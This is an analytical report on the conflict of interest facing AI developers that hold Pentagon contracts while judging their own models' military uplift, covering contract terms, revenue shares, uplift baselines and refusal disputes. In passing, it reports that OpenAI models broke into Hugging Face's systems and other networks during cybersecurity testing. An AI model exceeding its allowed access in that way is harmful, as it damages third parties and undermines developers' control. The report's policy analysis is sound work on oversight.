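# Conflicts of interest when AI developers both sell to militaries and judge military uplift

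## What is the conflict of interest?

OpenAI has a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Under it, the company builds prototype AI tools to "improve military advantage", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI also decides whether its own models have become dangerous. Under its published safety policy, it tests new models for, among other things, the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the harms it lists include the hacking of military systems. If OpenAI concludes that a model is capable enough, the policy requires extra safeguards or even a halt to development. The company therefore earns money by making a model useful to one military while also judging when that model would be too useful to a hostile one.

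Three competitors, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed contracts with the same ceiling in July 2025. All four contracts also include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", so the Pentagon is paying the companies to predict what dangers their own future models might bring.

Most people would say an AI developer has a conflict of interest if it both sells to militaries and judges military uplift. The term has a more exact meaning than in everyday speech, and under that meaning a conflict can exist even if nobody has done anything wrong.

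### The standard definition

Much later writing on conflicts of interest draws on the definition in Thompson (1993), *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*. Spevick (2003), *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest as conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". For example, a patient's welfare is a primary interest and financial gain is a secondary one. In 2009, a US Institute of Medicine committee adapted the definition, replacing the tendency with a risk. Its version, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence.

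On the committee's account, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has swayed anyone, so someone in that situation may be entirely honest. The committee left motives aside for practical reasons, since outsiders can rarely establish them and the motives behind an institution's decisions are even harder to determine. It also rejected the reply "judge my decision, not my finances", because most of the people a decision affects cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The influence does not have to be large or conscious, and the committee cited research suggesting that even small gifts may shift decisions.

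For an AI developer, the primary interest is an accurate and timely judgment of how dangerous a model is. The secondary interest is revenue, here from defence customers. A developer can have duties to outsiders even though it has taken no oath, unlike the doctors the committee was writing about, who have professional duties to patients. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy mentioned above, is partly a promise to outsiders, because the company wants the public and governments to be able to trust that it follows the policy. Some of the duty is now also legal, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

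A stronger objection is that some people at these companies may sincerely believe they have a duty to strengthen their own country's armed forces, even if they earned nothing from it. The committee called a clash between two duties a conflict of obligation and treated it as separate from a conflict of interest. A firm can have both, and removing the revenue would end only the conflict of interest.

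Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judges with six questions. Three concern the likelihood of undue influence: how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The other three concern the harm: how much the primary interest is worth, how far the consequences reach, and how accountable the decision-maker is to others. The committee advises comparing the money with the recipient's usual income, so a $200 million ceiling is hard to interpret without knowing what else the company earns. Discretion is easier to assess from the outset, because so much of it lies in how developers measure danger.

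### Uplift is a difference

Military uplift is the increase in what an armed force or armed group can do because it has an AI model, compared with what it could do without it. In other words, it is a subtraction:

uplift = performance with the model − performance without the model

Examining the model alone is not enough to find this number, because a tester also has to choose what "without" the model means, who the user is and what the user is trying to do.

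In an invented example, ten engineers try to write navigation software for a drone. Four succeed with textbooks and a search engine, seven with the chatbots already on the market, and eight with a new model. The new model adds four successes compared with textbooks and search, and one compared with existing chatbots. Both figures are correct, and a developer who prefers a small number can choose the second figure in good faith because it describes what the release changes.

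Developers have picked different baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The date matters because the gains of successive models add up when they are measured against a fixed early baseline. If the baseline moves forward with every release, total uplift could grow large through increases that each look too small to worry about.

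An early baseline is hard to recreate, though. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants in the group without the model may consult a chatbot after hours. Such help raises the comparison group's scores and makes the measured uplift too small, even if no one intends it.

The choice of user matters just as much. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological weapons concerns a "novice", meaning someone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. An army is closer to Anthropic's team, and often well beyond it, so a test on novices can't show how much an army would gain. It may gain little from advice that its own engineers could have given, but it may also gain more than a militia would, because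 it has the factories and test ranges to put good advice to use.

Testers can hardly ask volunteers to build weapons, so *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends harmless substitute tasks, along with studies that check whether success on them predicts success on the real task. It also recommends testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the people using it contributed anything or just passed on its output. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) largely avoids the term "uplift" because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

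Even so, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that measuring uplift is possible, and that the main technical difficulty is choosing the protocol. It also argues that such studies cannot rely on traditional statistical significance and must combine numbers with observations of how participants worked. That may well be right, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever interprets the results. The Institute of Medicine committee observed that the more closely research follows standard methods, the less room there is for improper influence. Uplift testing has few standard methods so far, and most of the work on it has been in biology, with much less on missiles, drones or targeting software.

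### Who decides that a model is dangerous

A frontier safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* or Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and most risk management of this kind remains voluntary. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these company policies.

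The main part of a framework is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates an unprecedented new route to such harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and during development as well for Critical ones.

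OpenAI describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so test scores are only part of the basis for it. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

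At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decisions on risk assessments and the release plans that depend on them. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. This review is a worthwhile safety check on sales, but it gives the same person a role in both the sale and the safety judgment. The board and a separate oversight trust are told of the decision afterwards, and must approve it in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

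The companies also write and revise the thresholds. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own. Companies might revise their rules often because they are learning about a new technology, or because the rules are starting to constrain them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

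### Three decisions

Revenue could influence a developer's decisions about whether to test for a capability, how to interpret the result, and what to do about it. A safeguard for one of these decisions may do nothing for another. For example, an auditor who checks every test result will not notice if the developer chose not to run a test.

The first decision is whether to test at all, and it leaves the least evidence. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria, including that the harm be measurable, severe and beyond what existing tools allow. Nuclear weapons did not meet the criteria in 2025, partly because OpenAI held that nobody can fully study their development without classified information. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power between states, but says that for now it will evaluate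 only AI research, which it considers easier to assess. Both explanations are reasonable, but each company was the sole judge of its own.

Events in summer 2026 show that people can interpret the same evidence very differently. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the break-in appeared to put the models at OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI did not classify them that way. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that a different model, Astra, was the first at that level. The experts had less information than OpenAI and may have been wrong, but OpenAI made the final decision.

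The decision closest to sales is what to do about a dangerous capability. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers while rating it Critical. OpenAI's 2025 policy permits further work on such a model once the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself sets. One kind of safeguard is to restrict access to trusted users, and OpenAI lists "trusted customer relationships" as a possible sign of trustworthiness. The list is only illustrative, but it means that a history of buying from the company could count as evidence that selling to the buyer is safe.

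A customer can also try to influence this decision directly. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for national security models with "minimal refusal rates", where the refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says that no active contract contains the wording, although a government lawyer had at first told the reporters that the document was the signed version. Even if the clause had survived, a permissive model for the US military would not necessarily have weakened the safeguards on the public one. The episode does show that the buyer had a view on how often the model should refuse and put it in writing.

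### The objection and the reply

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and a "subversion of democratic processes" when the consequences are life or death. In her view, developers' forecasts so far offer little evidence and favour risks that it suits the companies to discuss, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessment instead.

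The usual reply is that developers know their models best. The Pentagon accepted this in the contracts, which credit the companies with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". The reply has some merit, because an outsider with an ordinary subscription cannot run the tests that OpenAI's policy calls for. Those tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software and sometimes further training. Khlaaf says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into other companies' networks during testing, and she therefore doubts that the developers understand their products well enough to design the guardrails.

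Even if developers do have superior knowledge, that justifies including them in the judgment but not letting them make the final decision. In medical research, the Institute of Medicine committee would let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it, because the trial may not be safe without that scientist. The committee wanted such cases to be exceptional, and allowed them only where the benefits exceed the risks and someone has first reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

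Outsiders can also gain some of the developers' inside knowledge. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin working within the company. The listed subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and do not include military uplift. It is also unclear who should assess military uplift. Khlaaf believes decisions about warfare belong to states, but the part of the state that knows most about weapons is also the developers' customer.

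## What have AI developers sold to the military, and how much does it earn them?

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned customers from using its products for "military and warfare". According to *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024), the company removed those words that month, and a week later news broke that it was working on software for the Pentagon. OpenAI kept a narrower ban on using its technology for weapons. In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir, a software company with many military contracts, joined with US defence and intelligence agencies to provide AI services centred on OpenAI's GPT-4 model for classified work. By October, OpenAI had also partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps government departments buy from private companies.

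In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept.

On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced the four $200 million contracts described earlier. The money was for "agentic" software, meaning AI that carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision. The office also described a second channel, in which military commands and headquarters staff use AI models through other contractors' platforms, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System.

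The Intercept found that later versions of the contracts list additional Pentagon purchases, but the government redacted the descriptions. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI would place its own engineers with military units to help them use its models. OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for that work, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier's products from defence contracts.

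In May 2026, the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for its classified networks. The first reports counted seven companies and later ones eight. The Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* lists Google, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. SpaceX was included because it had absorbed xAI in February. The Pentagon did not say how much it would pay any of them, and an official said some had yet to sign formal contracts. OpenAI said its entry referred to an agreement it had made earlier in the year, so adding up the announcements would count that deal twice.

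By September, about 90% of Anthropic's classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Maven's users were by then working with models from OpenAI and xAI. In July, OpenAI also listed cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), though such partnerships need not involve payment.

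### Why a ceiling is not revenue

The four contracts of July 2025 are prototype agreements, a type of "other transaction" agreement that lets the Pentagon develop and try out new technology without following many of the standard federal procurement rules. These agreements suit companies that have never sold to the military and do not want to hire staff to handle the paperwork, and they suit the Pentagon when it does not yet know exactly what it wants. If companies competed for the original award, US law lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract without a new competition, so an agreement can be worth more to a developer than the payment for the prototype.

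The ceiling is the most the government can spend under the agreement as it stands. It is easy to confuse with the money the government has legally committed (its "obligations") or the money it has paid. A company can announce a $200 million contract but receive only a small part of it.

A contract's value can far exceed what the Pentagon has paid on it. In June 2026, the Pentagon hired the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal Federal under an other transaction agreement worth $281 million. By October it had paid about $31 million, or 11% of the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Official's Former Business Network Lands $350M in Contracts*. The contract was only four months old, so the gap will probably narrow.

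Federal AI contracts show a similar gap overall. In 2026, the government had committed $7.2 billion under contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion, or about 8%, according to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. At that ratio, the Pentagon would have committed about $16 million of a $200 million ceiling. This is not an estimate of what OpenAI or Google has received, because the ratio is an average over very different contracts, many of them new. But it shows that the ceiling could overstate the money committed by a factor of ten.

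### How much of each company's revenue is at stake

For the comparison with usual income that the Institute of Medicine committee advised, the ceiling can at least supply an upper limit. Suppose that a developer received the whole $200 million in equal parts over two years. It would earn $100 million a year from the contract, and the share of its revenue would be:

share = $100 million ÷ annual revenue

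At $100 million a year, the contract might have mattered to Anthropic's finances when the company signed it, but a year later the same sum would have been a very small share of its revenue. In the first half of 2025, just before it signed, Anthropic had revenue of $1.16 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. At that pace, $100 million a year would have been about 4% of revenue. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, which makes the share 2.2%. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue reached $33.24 billion, or about $44 billion a year, which makes it 0.2%. The share would be lower still at the pace of the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion, a figure that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes from the company's updated filing.

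On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, which Reuters saw before the filing became public, puts contracts with government agencies at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to a report in Mint. If that refers to 2025, the last full year, all government agencies together, civilian and military, paid Anthropic less than $46 million. The Pentagon contract ran for under half of that year and, at its full rate of $100 million a year, would have brought in about $46 million. The disclosure therefore confirms that the government share of revenue is small, but it cannot show how much of the contract's ceiling the Pentagon was using.

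SpaceX, by contrast, got 20.9% of its 2025 revenue from the US government, down from 24.2% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). Its 2025 revenue, including that of xAI and the social network X, was about $18.7 billion, so roughly $3.9 billion came from the government. The government's share would probably have been higher without those two businesses, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

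AI accounts for little of that $3.9 billion. Even if xAI had received $100 million in the year, that would have been under 3% of the total. SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main US national security launch programme in 2025, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. Some of the money comes from civilian agencies such as NASA.

xAI has more than $100 million riding on the Pentagon's approval, because the government that buys its Grok model also buys SpaceX's rockets and satellites, and a quarrel about one product could spread to the others. SpaceX told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, and that any deterioration could materially harm its chances of keeping existing work and winning more, according to the Reuters report in Mint. The government also relies on SpaceX for most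 of its launches, so it cannot easily punish the company. The AI arm has less money to spare than the group's total suggests. It lost $1.2 billion in 2025, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*, while the satellite business made most of the profit.

The share of revenue that comes from military work is harder to estimate for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Each has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, so a $100 million contract would provide less than 1% of it. For Google, whose parent company earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the share would be below 0.1%. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon received any of the four 2025 awards, and the Pentagon has not published a price for their classified-network deals.

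Company accounts are a poor guide to defence sales at firms of that size. US accounting rules require a listed company to report any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. SpaceX exceeds that threshold. A company with revenue of $400 billion could sell almost $40 billion to the government without having to report the total under this rule, so a missing figure is not evidence that the business is small. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell many kinds of computing services, so a total for government sales would not show how much came from AI models.

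| Company | Ceiling of July 2025 contract | Classified-network deal announced in May 2026 | Government's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | $200 million | Yes | 20.9% in 2025, from all US agencies |
| Anthropic | $200 million | No | Below 1%, from all agencies |
| OpenAI | $200 million | Yes | Below 1% from the 2025 contract, even at the full ceiling |
| Google | $200 million | Yes | Below 0.1% from the 2025 contract, even at the full ceiling |
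| Microsoft | None | Yes | Unclear, since the Pentagon gave no price |
| Amazon | None | Yes | Unclear, since the Pentagon gave no price |

On these figures, direct military revenue looks too small to sway most of the developers. Only SpaceX depends heavily on the government, mainly because of its rockets and satellites. However, revenue share measures only one kind of financial interest, and possibly not the largest.

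### What the revenue share leaves out

AI developers make some military sales through other companies. An integrator such as Palantir combines AI models with maps, sensor data and other software, and sells the result to the Pentagon. The integrator pays the developer for the model, so the developer may record the money as a sale to a business. Anthropic's figure of less than 1% refers to contracts with government agencies, so it appears to exclude such sales.

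OpenAI's early military work was hard to trace. In October 2024, the Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI, worth between $4 million and $60 million each. None named OpenAI as the contractor, but Lazzaro notes that the company could have worked through partners that held the main contract.

Outsiders can set only a loose upper limit on these indirect sales. No single customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra. Sales through any one integrator therefore came to at most about $3.3 billion. That limit is 33 times the yearly value of the Pentagon contract. The true amount could be tiny, especially since Michael said in September that Palantir's work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier.

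Developers also have an interest in contracts they have not yet won. The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from $4.6 billion in 2024 to $91.8 billion in 2026, by Brookings' count. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of the 2026 total, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Much of this money will go to consultants and other technology firms, and the gap between commitments and potential value is a reason to doubt that the government will spend it all. But a developer that expects to win even 2% of $90 billion expects $1.8 billion, nine times the ceiling of its first contract.

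Political events can quickly change those expectations. The Trump administration wanted nearly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 financial year, through a separate spending bill. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, analysts thought the bill probably would not pass, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Even the full amount would not all have gone to language models, since autonomous warfare also needs drones.

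The Pentagon's buying strategy also makes each developer's future sales less certain. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and that the department now wants several because the leading model changes every month or even every week. A developer that has won a contract can therefore soon lose the work to a rival, which gives the Pentagon more influence than it would have over a sole supplier. No developer can count on a large share of the market, so each should expect less revenue.

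How much a developer cares about these prospects will depend on its other commitments. Mint reports that Anthropic has agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing. A company with bills of that size needs its revenue to keep growing for years. It could see the military as a valuable long-term customer, or as a minor one beside the businesses that already buy its products, and the sums alone aren't enough to tell which.

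Government goodwill may matter more than either indirect sales or future contracts, because a government can affect sales to everyone else. The US government supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but in June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned them off for all its customers to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions, and the models became available again. Commerce is a separate department from the Pentagon, and the restrictions may have been unrelated to the dispute over military use.

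Anthropic treats the military dispute as a commercial risk. According to Mint, the company warns in its prospectus of "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the supply-chain risk designation and from the president's order that federal agencies stop using its models. Companies routinely list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that such losses are likely. But Mint describes Anthropic's warning as broader than usual, because it covers the effect of the government's attitude on commercial customers and partners.

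The planned share sale makes goodwill even more valuable. Reuters reported that the offering could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If a dispute with the government reduced that value by just 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion, or 200 times the yearly value of the Pentagon contract. Some of the company's decision-makers would not share in the loss. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members should have no financial stake in the company, and which can elect and remove a majority of the board. But the chief executive, who makes the final decisions on risk assessments, is a co-founder, and the co-founders will together control just over half of the votes on most other matters.

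Anthropic's results since the dispute suggest that it has survived losing the government's goodwill. The president's order came in February 2026 and the designation soon after, yet Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half of the year. Growth slowed that quarter, as Nolan reports, and Anthropic returned to an operating loss, but a company that had grown more than tenfold in a year would probably have slowed at some point anyway. Nobody can know how much it would have earned without the dispute. Other developers cannot assume that they would fare as well, because few companies have demand growing fast enough to hide the loss of both a customer and its goodwill.

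## How can one capability be both a selling point and a hazard?

Under the four contracts of July 2025, the Pentagon pays AI developers both to make their models more useful in war and to forecast the dangers of those models. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and reported on in September 2026. The government blacked out much of the text, so the documents show what the Pentagon was buying more clearly than how the arrangements work in practice.

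### What the contracts buy

All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts also call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This is ordinary product development, in which engineers build a tool, military staff try it, and the engineers improve it.

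Under the same contracts, the Pentagon also buys the companies' "risk forecasting", which is meant to spare it "strategic surprise". Such a forecast can also work as an advertisement, even if the developer doesn't exaggerate. If a developer tells the Pentagon that next year's model will be able to plan an air raid with little human help, officials learn of a danger, because a rival state may soon have something similar, but they also learn what they could buy next year.

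The Pentagon may give the companies benchmark datasets (standard sets of test problems) for military uses of AI and brief them on its missions and the threats it faces. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to give briefings on how US adversaries use AI.

Realistic test problems from the Pentagon could help a developer judge how dangerous its models are, because it could measure skills that it would otherwise have to guess at. OpenAI, for example, left nuclear weapons out of the risks it tracks closely partly because it lacked classified information. But the Pentagon presumably chose the problems to test whether a model helps its own staff, so the results may not show much about what a militia would gain. If the problems are secret, outsiders also cannot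 check the results.

The contracts also give a purpose for the Pentagon's briefings, which is to inform the "development / release of technologies". The customer therefore has a recognised way to influence when a developer releases a model, a decision that a frontier safety framework is supposed to govern. That influence could be helpful if, for example, the Pentagon told the developer that a hostile group was looking for a particular tool, which would be a good reason to delay releasing it.

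Under OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, the engineers whom the company agreed to place with the military can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI counts its staff's involvement as a safeguard, because engineers with security clearances will help the government while cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI's employees are thus supposed both to help the customer get more out of the model and to help ensure that it respects the limits.

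People working on site may well notice misuse that nobody at the company's head office could see. But they would have to report on colleagues they work with every day, and the Institute of Medicine committee treated a long, close relationship as a sign that undue influence is more likely. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the closeness of the work casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon.

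The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might show who can check the system and what they can do if they find a problem. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so those companies may have agreed to something similar. US senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). OpenAI has published some of its clauses, including the permission for "all lawful purposes" and the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not the oversight section.

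### Reading one test score two ways

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 military planning problems, and it solves 80, compared with 60 for the previous model. The scores don't show who will use the model, so anyone drawing a conclusion from them has to assume a user. A salesperson assumes an American headquarters and treats the improvement as a reason to buy, while a safety assessor worries about the same improvement because they assume a hostile headquarters.

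The same is largely true of other military skills. A model that finds more vehicles in satellite photographs helps an American analyst get through a backlog, and would help a hostile analyst just as much. Software that keeps a drone on course in high winds improves any drone that runs it, including an enemy's.

A developer's safety work bases its assumed user on a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes processes for developing threat models and related risk scenarios. The sales team needs a similar description of who the customer is and what the customer wants to do. Even when both descriptions are careful, the developer can reach opposite conclusions from the same score.

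In cybersecurity, one capability has already been both a selling point and a hazard. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its new models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's Fouad Matin said the main reason was the models' ability to work for long periods. An AI agent is of little use if it can't keep working on a long task, so the Pentagon had been paying for the same ability since July, when CDAO announced the contracts for agentic AI.

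Matin also said that attacks of this kind would be easy to catch in "any defended environment". So the danger depended on the assumed target as well as the assumed attacker. An evaluator could rate the same model quite differently if the target were a well-guarded bank rather than a small hospital with old computers.

A customer and an assessor won't always judge a capability the same way, because different users can tolerate different amounts of error. Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. If a model correctly identified targets nine times out of ten, an army trying to spare civilians should reject it, but an armed group that doesn't care whom it hits might find it good enough. A capability can therefore become a hazard before it is fit to sell, and a test based only on a professional army's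 standard would miss this.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a military staff takes 10 hours to plan the movement of a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers. With a new model, it takes 4 hours.

In its sales document, the developer would probably state that the model cuts planning time by 60%, from 10 hours to 4, or that staff can plan two and a half times as fast. In its hazard assessment, the developer has to start from what a hostile user would gain. A hostile army with equally skilled planners would also save 6 hours, so the danger would be as large as the advertised benefit.

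However, the developer could choose a different baseline. If chatbots already on the market cut the task to 5 hours, the new model saves only 1 hour. The developer could also choose a different user, such as an armed group with no trained planners. That group needs 40 hours without AI and still needs 30 with the new model, because nobody in it can easily spot mistakes in the model's plans.

| Assumed user | Baseline | Hours without the new model | Hours with it | Hours saved | Reduction |
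|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's staff | No AI | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Hostile army with similar staff | No AI | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Hostile army with similar staff | Existing chatbots | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Armed group without trained planners | No AI | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Armed group without trained planners | Existing chatbots | 32 | 30 | 2 | 6% |

Suppose the developer's framework required extra safeguards for any model that cut planning time by at least half. The model would cross that threshold only if the assessor both assumed that the user was a hostile army and compared the model with no AI. The developer could report a 60% reduction in its brochure and a 6% reduction in its safety report, and both figures would be accurate.

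Compared with having no AI, the armed group saves more hours than the army (10 against 6) but a smaller share of its time (25% against 60%). An assessor's choice to measure hours or percentages would therefore determine which of the two worried them more.

Planning time is a crude measure. A plan finished in 4 hours might be worse than one that took 10, so a careful assessor would ask experienced officers to grade the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. The value of saving time also depends on how quickly the enemy can prepare. If the defenders need 8 hours to get ready, cutting planning time from 10 hours to 4 would let an attacker catch them unprepared, but cutting it from 40 hours to 30 would make no difference.

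The dependence on the enemy also gives the customer a stake in the hazard assessment. Military advantage is relative, and in the example it could be written as:

advantage = the enemy's planning time − the customer's planning time

If only the customer has the model, its advantage is 10 − 4 = 6 hours. If both sides have it, the advantage is 4 − 4 = 0. The Pentagon loses much of what it paid for if a hostile army gets the same model, so it has a good reason to want strict controls. A developer eager to please the Pentagon would also be making the model safer in this respect. But the Pentagon has less reason to care about groups that threaten only other countries, and its interest in keeping the model away from enemies doesn't protect against misuse by its own staff.

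### Refusals as a defect and as a safeguard

A skilled model is useful only if it does the work. A safety assessor counts a public chatbot's refusal to help plan an attack as a safeguard, but a military customer whose staff makes the same request counts the refusal as a fault.

Refusals of this kind were part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Anthropic's model, Claude, refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Pentagon officials argued that Claude's openly stated limits left commanders unsure whether it would carry out a lawful task when needed, though they did not claim that Anthropic had sabotaged it.

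A federal appeals court in Washington accepted that uncertainty as a legitimate security concern. It rejected Anthropic's challenge on 25 September 2026 in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. PJ Media reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate" in the law. In August, a federal judge in California had ruled against the Pentagon over a parallel designation under a different, narrower law. The courts had to decide what the Pentagon may do as a buyer, not whether Claude's refusals were wise.

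Anthropic had itself treated fewer refusals as a selling point. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists as an improvement that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", and says they went through the same safety testing as its other models. There is a sensible case for this, because an intelligence analyst with a security clearance works with secret documents all day, while a public chatbot should be wary of a stranger who pastes them in. The analyst's model can refuse less often without the public chatbot doing the same.

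The clause calling for "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI would have gone further, since it was not limited to classified material. It is still disputed whether OpenAI agreed to it. The Intercept found the clause in a document labelled P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract. OpenAI and the government recorded their agreement to an expanded P00003 in a separate document signed on 6 February 2026. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts and no drafts, and none of the documents it received was labelled "draft".

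OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the clause after OpenAI rejected it. The Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then suggested that there might be "wires crossing" between the released documents and the signed contract.

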